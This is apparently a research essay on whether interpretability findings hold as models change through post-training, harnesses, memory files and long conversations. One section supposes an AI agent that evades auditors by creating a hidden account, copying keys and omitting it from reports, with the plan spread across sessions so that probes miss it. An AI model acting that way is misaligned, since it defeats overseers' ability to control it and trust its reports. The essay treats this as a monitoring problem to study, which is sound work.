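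The searches of web pages suggest that a base model has directions for many traits before anyone turns it into an assistant, which is plausible because it has to predict text by and about all kinds of people. However, the researchers tested steering only in the chat versions, so they didn't show that these directions influence behaviour in base models. Finding a direction for arrogance in a base model also doesn't show that the model has one for the assistant character as a whole.

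Their work also shows that directions are hard to compare when they come from few examples. A direction built from eight stories for each side could tell new stories apart well, but two directions built from separate sets of that size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity was above 0.9. A researcher who used a few examples in an old model and a few in its successor might think the direction had moved when most of the difference was noise. The refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* came from 32 prompts of each kind, so noise may account for some of the differences between them, though the researchers did compare independent samples of the same category where they had enough data.

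### Coordinates, translated directions and regularities

The raw coordinates of a direction are the part of a finding least likely to carry over between models, because models can differ in width or by a rotation. They can survive, though, when one model is a further-trained version of another. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model could also be used to reduce misalignment in others that were fine-tuned differently. But another vector that also caused misalignment had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the extracted directions, so finding a known direction in a new model doesn't rule out a different one that causes the same behaviour.

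In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that survived and could predict whether the model would become misaligned. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but tests showed misalignment only once the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. A feature already present before fine-tuning could therefore warn of a change that the tests missed.

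Sadeghi and Becker found the same gap between translated probes and translated steering vectors for a third concept, "unknown", whose direction mostly separates questions a model will decline to answer from ones it can answer correctly. The translated direction kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance performance as a probe, but as a steering vector it had only 30% to 79% of the native effect in making models admit ignorance when they were unsure and wrong. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which the researchers fitted on neutral text and which predicted activations less well on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

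Their experiments also come closer to comparing an old model with a new one than those of Armstrong and colleagues, because they pair Llama-3.1-8B with the more recent Qwen3.5-9B. For sentiment, both the probe and the steering vector from Llama kept at least 80% of the native effect in Qwen. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one simple concept in one pair of fairly small models.

The pattern that persists most widely is that a direction for the concept exists and can be found by subtracting averages. This held in nearly all the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, but their high recovery figures include only target models whose own direction worked. That requirement excluded Mistral for refusal and the two smallest models for ARC. It would also exclude a future model that controlled refusal in a way no single direction could capture, so the average would not reflect that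 change.

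## Does post-training build new mechanisms or use old ones better?

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) attributes most of the recent progress in AI models' reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on 500 competition mathematics problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B got 61% right, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers made from that base model by reinforcement learning, got 96%.

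Post-training is the closest researchers can get to studying a model before and after a capability jump. The base model and the reasoning model have the same architecture, and the reasoning model starts from the base model's weights, so researchers can often compare their activations directly instead of fitting a map between them. If post-training mostly teaches a model to make better use of the mechanisms it already has, someone who has studied the base model already understands many of the reasoning model's parts. If it builds new mechanisms, each round of post-training could make some findings about the base model obsolete.

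### What repeated sampling shows

Most of the dispute so far concerns outputs. Researchers give a model $k$ tries at a problem and count it as solved if any try is correct. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given try. Training turns it into a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 80%. With 64 tries, the base model scores 96% and the trained model still 80%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

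In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that post-trained models did better than base models when given few tries at a problem, but that base models sometimes matched or overtook them when both had many. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 grade-school maths problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It was right on 23.5% of single tries, and it solved 60% of the problems within four tries, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. The base model was evidently close to solving these problems already, so the result is weak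 evidence about harder ones. Repeated sampling also counts a problem as solved when faulty reasoning happens to end in the right number.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by controlling which strategies a 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers, so the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and had to apply a series of steps. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In other problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first type, and undoing the steps from the end suits the second.

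The researchers first trained three versions of the model on worked examples of two to five steps. One version saw the forward strategy, one the backward strategy, and one a random mixture of both. All three got about 80% of such problems right. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version that knew both strategies reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which strategy suited which problem and partly by making fewer mistakes within each. No new strategy appeared in any version.

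From the outside, this could look like a new ability. When 90% of the training problems suited the forward strategy, the model came to use it about 90% of the time, up from half. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the spread of self-correction in reasoning models could have a similar cause. But they identified strategies from the model's written solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuits behind those strategies changed.

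Other controlled experiments have found that reinforcement learning can teach models to chain skills together, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues count as improving an old strategy. Whether chaining is a new mechanism depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. If a model can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately and then learns to compute $f(g(x))$, her earlier explanations of $f$ and $g$ may still hold. But she also needs to find whatever passes the output of $g$ to $f$, which may not have existed before.

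### Old representations, new responses

Evidence from model internals suggests that a reasoning model can respond to a representation that its base model has but doesn't use in the same way. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they abandon a line of thought, typically with a word like "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

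They ran the distilled model's reasoning through the base model and recorded the base model's activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the reasoning backtracked. They then subtracted the overall average activation to get a direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, with about as strong an effect as a direction computed from its own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack when added to its activations.

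A researcher could therefore have found this direction before post-training and used it unchanged afterwards. But steering the base model with it would have given her no reason to connect it with backtracking, and any conclusions about its effects on behaviour would have been out of date after post-training. Something later in the network had apparently learned to respond to the direction, but Ward and colleagues didn't identify what.

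The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the distilled model's text and didn't reliably indicate when the model was about to backtrack. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the direction did. The study covers one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues present it mainly as proof that such reuse can happen.

Venhoff and colleagues tried to find out how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from reuse. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model only influences when to steer it:

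1. The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the results. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. They run the reasoning model's text through the base model and find the tokens where the two models would choose differently. For each category, they train a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice, and a small network that sets how hard to push.
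3. To answer a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it.
4. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

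$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 97.2%, and their hybrid scored 95.5%, recovering 94% of the gap between them. The table gives recovery for all nine pairs. MATH-500 is the set of 500 competition problems, and the last column covers 1,000 other problems from the same source.

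| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% |
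| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The average is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average over the first two test sets; the average over all three is about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also adds new ones from the teacher model.

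The fairest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-32B, because both started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored above 95% on MATH-500. The hybrid scored 82% with Open-Reasoner-Zero and 66% with R1-Distill. The two models also differ in their training data and who trained them, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may also have been worse at capturing what distillation changed.

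The controls show that the choice of vector matters. In two pairs trained by reinforcement learning, full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. With randomly chosen categories they recovered 20% to 28%, and with random vectors they did worse than the base model alone. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in these pairs, so a few vectors probably couldn't have determined the answers. But the reasoning model still processes every token and marks where it differs from the base model. Part of the hybrid's success may come from detecting where the base model is about to make a mistake, which could require abilities the base model lacks.

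In the same table, the hybrids recovered at least 83% of the gap on competition problems for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 49% to 60% for the two largest. The larger models also gained more from training, so the unrecovered part of the gap is larger in absolute terms too. This could be a limit of the method, or reinforcement learning could be doing more than improving when a model uses its existing mechanisms, once the model is large enough and the problems are hard enough.

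Du and colleagues found another sign that steering can't reproduce all the gains from training. They identified features in a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model that seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them cut accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 24%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But activating the arithmetic features in the starting model improved accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote its answer, whereas in the starting model they faded. Training may therefore have added a new ability to sustain features that already existed.

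### How far do the activations move?

To measure such changes during training, Du and colleagues used a fixed dictionary. They saved 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, pooled the activations and trained one sparse autoencoder on all of them. Separate autoencoders would number their features arbitrarily, but in a shared one, feature 4974 is the same direction at every checkpoint. The drift of a feature $f$ is the change in its average activation from the start of training to the end:

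$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T)-\bar{a}_f(0)$$

The drift was gradual and mostly in about ten features. In a comparison of five layers, the largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the deepest of the five. The features that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off formulas. Some of those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem.

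Most of the model's measured improvement also came from formatting. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag. Over the main training run, the share of answers that were both correct and properly tagged rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 31%. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model had much the same effect as training, raising the two figures to 19% and 33%.

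After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, had risen from 30% to 41%. Formatting changed first, and reasoning improved more slowly. About 86% of the total strengthening of features was complete within 50 steps. A researcher who stopped then would have concluded that reinforcement learning taught the model little except how to format its answers.

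The small drift may not generalize. Du and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reason, so they could have missed changes that appear only partway through a solution. The main model had already been through post-training as an assistant. Whether the drift is small also depends on the measure, since the overlap between the sets of active features at the start and end fell to 72%. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed similar formatting features, but tests of what those features caused were inconclusive. Du and colleagues also describe a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but don't report its results.

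A small change to the weights also wouldn't show that post-training only uses old mechanisms better. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jake Ward, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, in which adapters that make only the simplest possible change to each weight matrix recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. This suggests base models need little adjustment to reason well. But a few parameters can be enough to build a new mechanism, as they were for the induction head in a toy transformer.

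Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2026 that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after training. A developer who has both versions of the model may therefore be able to detect what training added, even if no earlier finding covers it. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem might leave traces that are harder to read, since they wouldn't all concern one subject.

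### Does reasoning training reorganize a model?

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They say their results suggest that reasoning training "globally reorganizes latent dynamics", where "latent dynamics" means how a model's activations change from one sentence of its reasoning to the next.

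They recorded activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a shorter vector $z_t$. Then they fitted a model with a small number of hidden states, each with its own rule for predicting the next vector:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at sentence $t$, $A$ and $b$ define that state's rule, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Harrasse and colleagues call the states latent policy states. One state might cover sentences that express doubt or check earlier work, and another might cover sentences that give a final answer. A table gives the probability that the model stays in each state or moves to any other.

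Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with their reasoning versions on four sets of problems. The paper's title refers to persistence, the chance that the next sentence is in the same state as the current one. Persistence rose clearly in two pairs of models, barely changed in a third and fell slightly in the fourth. The researchers therefore put more weight on a score for transition structure, which measures how far the probabilities of moving between states are from being equal. That score rose in all four pairs.

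That score mostly repeats the other measures. If a model stays in its current state with probability $p$ and is otherwise equally likely to move to any of the other $K-1$ states, the score is exactly

$$p-\frac{1}{K}$$

A model with three states and a persistence of 0.78 would score 0.45. With six states and the same persistence, it would score 0.61, even though its moves between different states would still be completely random. The table compares this formula with the scores that Harrasse and colleagues report, using their estimate of how many states the model effectively uses.

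| Reasoning model | States: base → reasoning | Persistence | Reported score | $p-1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

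The averages show that reasoning models use more states, stay in them longer, or both. Because the formula comes within 0.02 of every reported score, the averages give no separate evidence that reasoning models move between different states in a more orderly way.

The evidence that distilled models stay in each state longer is stronger than the averages suggest. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of states at five, the distilled models stayed longer than their base models in all 12 combinations of distilled model and problem set. They also stayed longer on the GSM8K problems that both models had solved, so whether the answers were right doesn't fully explain the difference. On those problems, the 14-billion-parameter base model stayed in a state for 2.9 sentences on average, and its distilled version for 8.7.

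However, each model's activations came from text it wrote itself. A model that has learned from R1 may spend several sentences in a row checking its work, and any network processing that text might stay in a "checking" state for just as long. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same text through both models. Without a similar control, we can't tell how much of the change comes from how the model processes text and how much comes from the text it writes.

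Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the states affect behaviour, by steering base models towards transitions typical of their reasoning versions. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its tries, and the steered model solved between 22% and 60% of them within eight new tries. Some of this improvement could come from the new tries alone. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and without steering it would still have a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next eight tries. A fairer test would also give the unsteered model eight new tries and would try steering in random directions.

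Harrasse and colleagues applied the rules fitted to each model to the other. On average, the base model's rules predicted the reasoning model's activations 25% less well than the reasoning model's own rules did. In the opposite direction, the loss was 17%. A description of the base model's dynamics would thus keep about three-quarters of its predictive value after reasoning training. The researchers interpret this as training reorganizing "a dynamical scaffold already present in the base model".

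### Distillation or reinforcement learning?

The type of training accounts for part of the disagreement. None of the four reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Three were distilled, and the fourth, QwQ-32B, was trained with a mix of examples and reinforcement learning. Distilled and mixed models were also the ones that Venhoff and colleagues couldn't reproduce by steering the base model, so both groups found substantial changes in the same kind of model. Harrasse and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding whole solutions would make states more persistent, but they would need pairs like the Open-Reasoner-Zero ones to test this.

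The division isn't clean, though, because the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found survived in a distilled model. Distillation can evidently reuse an old representation and also add mechanisms that respond to it.

The two groups also measured different things. If a model learns when to check its work, the order of its states will change even if it checks the same way as before. "Learning when" and "reorganizing the dynamics" could then be two descriptions of one change. Whether it counts as reorganization depends on the scale at which we describe the algorithm. A circuit that checks a sum may run the same algorithm in both models, while the procedure for solving a whole problem is new. A researcher's account of the circuit would still hold, but her predictions about what the model will do over a hundred sentences would not. The longer procedure may matter more for safety,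 because an old probe for deception might work at every step without revealing that the steps now form a plan.

The evidence that post-training mostly reuses existing mechanisms is fairly good for short reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics in small open models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps and Du and colleagues for a few thousand, and no model in any of these comparisons has more than 32 billion parameters. Companies carried out the largest reinforcement-learning runs of 2026 internally, on models whose base versions outsiders can't examine. Those runs are closer to the prolonged training that Liu and colleagues credit with new abilities, and new mechanisms seem most likely to appear in them.

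An open model could still provide a better test. Researchers would need a long training run after which the model reliably solves problems its base version never solves in thousands of tries. They could train a fixed dictionary on activations from throughout the solutions, look for features that appear only late in the run, and remove them to see whether the new ability disappears.

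## What happens when capability grows but the weights do not change?

Soares expects many of an AI's gains to come from outside gradient descent, just as most human knowledge comes from culture rather than genes. Language models already gain ability in several ways that don't change their weights. A long context lets a model work from a whole codebase or a week of messages. The program around the model, which developers call its scaffolding or harness, can save notes between sessions, run code that the model writes and return the results to the model. It can also run several copies of a model and pass messages between them.

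### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

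| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It scored far higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

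OpenAI had described the likely reason two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's own tests, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

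The comparison is weaker evidence about gains outside training than it appears. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Provider Adapter partly restores the conditions they were trained under. Reasoning and compaction also changed together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize tested only behaviour, so nobody knows whether Astra's activations represented the games differently under the two harnesses.

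New weights also raised the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness then added the other 37 points.

In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. A researcher who searched the network for a route-finding circuit might find nothing, because the algorithm would be in a Python file, which would be much easier to read than a circuit.

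### What stays fixed

This can be read as good news for interpretability. If the weights haven't changed, every circuit researchers have found is still there, and an attention head that copies tokens in a short prompt can do the same in a long one.

But many findings are about activations, which depend on the context as well as the weights. So a high reading from a truth probe may not mean "true" in contexts unlike those used to build it. Most of the directions discussed so far came from single prompts or short texts, whereas a model with a memory and a long history may mostly run in very different contexts.

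### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how much this matters, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They assembled yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a common kind of probe, on the activations from 90% of the questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, and kept the rest for testing.

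To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the right and wrong answers to question $q_i$. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If they later score −1 and 1, it adds −2, because the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual.

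The researchers first fitted the direction on questions with no earlier conversation. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of false answers. On new questions the margin became negative, and a direction for ethics also reversed. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction might therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

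To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by what is actually true. This gave them a direction that identified true answers whether or not the model was playing the game. They then tested it in two conversations, one where the model discusses whether it is conscious and another where it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

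The more robust direction reversed too, but only for questions related to the conversation. For general questions the margin stayed roughly the same. The model's answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
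| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Some of the stability on general questions may come from the method, because the researchers chose layers where the probe worked on such questions in these same conversations. However, the results came in the same order in every layer they analysed. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about the right answers to questions about consciousness.

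The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had produced its side, but the first came from an earlier publication and another language model wrote the second. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the direction reversed in much the same way. So these changes don't depend on the model having generated the claims, and it may be enough for the claims to appear in its context as its own words.

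Whose words they are seems to matter. Science fiction stories that a user had requested changed the margin much less. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid much, but not all, of the reversal.

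The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. The smallest model may just be worse at using a long context, and three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. In Qwen3-14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a preceding conversation. Still, Armstrong and colleagues found that truth directions generally worked better in larger models on isolated questions. If both results hold more widely, a more capable model could have a clearer truth direction in short prompts and a less dependable one in long conversations.

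The effect of steering could also reverse. For this test the researchers fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer. Adding it in an empty context made the model more likely to say yes to questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakra conversation made the model more likely to say no. For questions about consciousness, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

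Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish how these changes happen. They read the factuality direction after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't show that it influences what the model says. The steering test doesn't show this either, because it used a different direction. They think the activations may adjust to whatever role the model is playing, which would explain why the changes reverse so quickly and why stories have little effect.

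If that's right, the direction may always have stood for something like "what this speaker would present as true" rather than for truth itself. The two coincide when the speaker is an ordinary assistant. The original finding would then have been incomplete, and the model wouldn't have reorganized. Alternatively, the model could still represent the truth about chakras along another direction. A researcher could check this by looking for a direction that classifies these questions correctly both before and after the conversation. Either way, a lie detector based on the first direction would fail during the conversation, even though the weights hadn't changed.

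### Maps that form in context

A long context can also give familiar words new relationships to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was adjacent on the grid to the one before it. They then plotted the model's average activation for each word in two dimensions, and the plot came to look like the grid.

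They measured this with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model suddenly reorganizes its representations and that this allows it to do the task.

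An older finding still held in a version of this test. Joshua Engels and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues placed the days around a ring in a scrambled order. The usual circle remained in the two dimensions along which the activations varied most, and a ring in the new order appeared in the next two. With enough context the model followed the new order, so someone who looked only at the first two dimensions would have missed the structure relevant to the task.

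In a 2026 post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Andy Arditi argues that the grid needs no new mechanism. The model can solve the task with an induction circuit, he says, because any word that followed "apple" earlier is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Removing 32 other heads at random left it at about 85%.

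The same circuit could produce the grid as a side effect. Previous-token heads add information about the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. For example, three words in a row, A, B and C, might start with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are all 1.41 apart. Adding the average of each word's neighbours gives (1, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1). Now A and B are only 0.71 apart, as are B and C, while A and C are still 1.41 apart. The vectors lie on a line in the right order, although each word was only combined with its neighbours.

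In the real model, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid, but removing the induction heads didn't. This is a strong case of an earlier finding carrying over, because a mechanism that researchers first found in small transformers explains most of what looked like a reorganization in a much larger one. The explanation is incomplete, though, because previous-token heads are active from the start and the grid appears only after many words.

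In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model both copies and infers the overall structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found the two shapes in separate dimensions of the activations, whereas they expected copying to blend them. They also inserted late-layer activations from a grid context into a ring context. The model then favoured grid neighbours, even pairs that had never been adjacent in the ring context. But the grid context was long enough that it almost certainly contained those pairs, so the inserted activations could have carried the results of copying. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses a general signal for "grid" or "ring". Adding one direction recovered 45% of the difference between the two contexts, while random directions had almost no effect.

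A model may make little use of a structure that its activations clearly encode. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models a random walk over a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as naming the word two places below another. The models did poorly even when their activations encoded the grid. They got about 40% right on the smaller grid. When the researchers wrote out each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%.

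The 2025 reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also failed on grids they had to infer, but did almost perfectly when given written coordinates. A model can evidently use some information much better once it is in plain text. That may be one reason notes and retained reasoning help so much, though nobody has tested this explanation on Astra.

### Reading a plan that is stored in a file

After a session ends, the next instance of the model normally receives only the text that the harness has saved. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might learn on Monday that auditors will remove some of its access on Friday, and decide to evade them. It might then create a second account and write in its memory file: "Account B ready. Thursday: copy keys to B. Leave B out of report."

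On Thursday, a new instance reads the file and copies the keys. The file doesn't mention the auditors, so this instance may process the job as routine maintenance. On Friday, a third instance writes the weekly report without account B, following an instruction in its notes.

Suppose a researcher has a deception probe that works perfectly in all three sessions. It would probably respond on Monday, when the model forms the plan. On Thursday it could correctly show nothing, even though the system is carrying out a deceptive plan. She could study Thursday's forward pass (the computation that produces a single token) to find out which line of the file led the model to copy the keys. That wouldn't show her why the line was there or what Friday's report would leave out.

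She would have to read the file and examine the model's activations from when it wrote the note on Monday. She could also run a causal test on the file, as she would on an attention head, by deleting "Leave B out of report" and rerunning Friday's session several times. If account B then consistently appears in the report, that line caused the omission. This requires a developer to keep every version of the file and a record of what each instance read.

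Researchers can usually read plans in files more easily than activations, but the notes don't have to be in ordinary language. With the standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, including entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize could interpret these because it knew the game. With the Provider Adapter, which gave better scores, ARC Prize couldn't see the preserved reasoning at all. OpenAI describes that reasoning as messages, so it can presumably inspect more of it than outside evaluators can.

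Several agents could also carry out the same plan at the same time. One could create the account, another copy the keys and a third write the report, each following a single instruction. If one agent coordinates the others, a probe might detect the plan in that agent's activations. If the plan took shape through many small exchanges, no single agent's activations might contain all of it. Probes and circuit diagrams could still be accurate for every copy of the model, but researchers would also have to trace which messages changed what the other agents did.

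## Do today's models lack the kind of thinking the argument is about?

Most of the earlier findings that researchers have retested still hold on later models, at least in part. A defender of the sharp-left-turn argument can reply that he expected this, because the tools in Soares's brain-scanning story also kept working until abstract thought appeared. If today's models still lack that kind of thought, a refusal direction that carries over from one model to the next is weak evidence about what will happen once they develop it.

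This reply is useful only if someone can specify what today's models lack. Otherwise, no result could count against the argument. In 2022 Soares described the missing ingredient as "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. His description covers what such a system could achieve but not the kind of thinking it would need, so researchers don't know what to look for inside a model.

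### Learning that builds on itself

Steven Byrnes gave a more specific answer in early 2025. He uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI gains open-ended autonomous learning, the ability to keep extending its own knowledge without people supplying new data or training. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, can do this for chess by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can provide the same kind of feedback by checking formal proofs.

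No program can check a business strategy or a theory in economics this way. People judge these partly by experiment and partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits what they already know. People developed modern mathematics without proof assistants, and their discernment improved as they did so.

Byrnes argued that language models' judgments don't accumulate, not that the models lack discernment. A scientist who realises an idea is wrong stops believing it, and eventually someone removes it from the textbooks the next generation learns from. A model that detects a mistake can use the correction for the rest of its context window, but its weights stay the same until people train it again.

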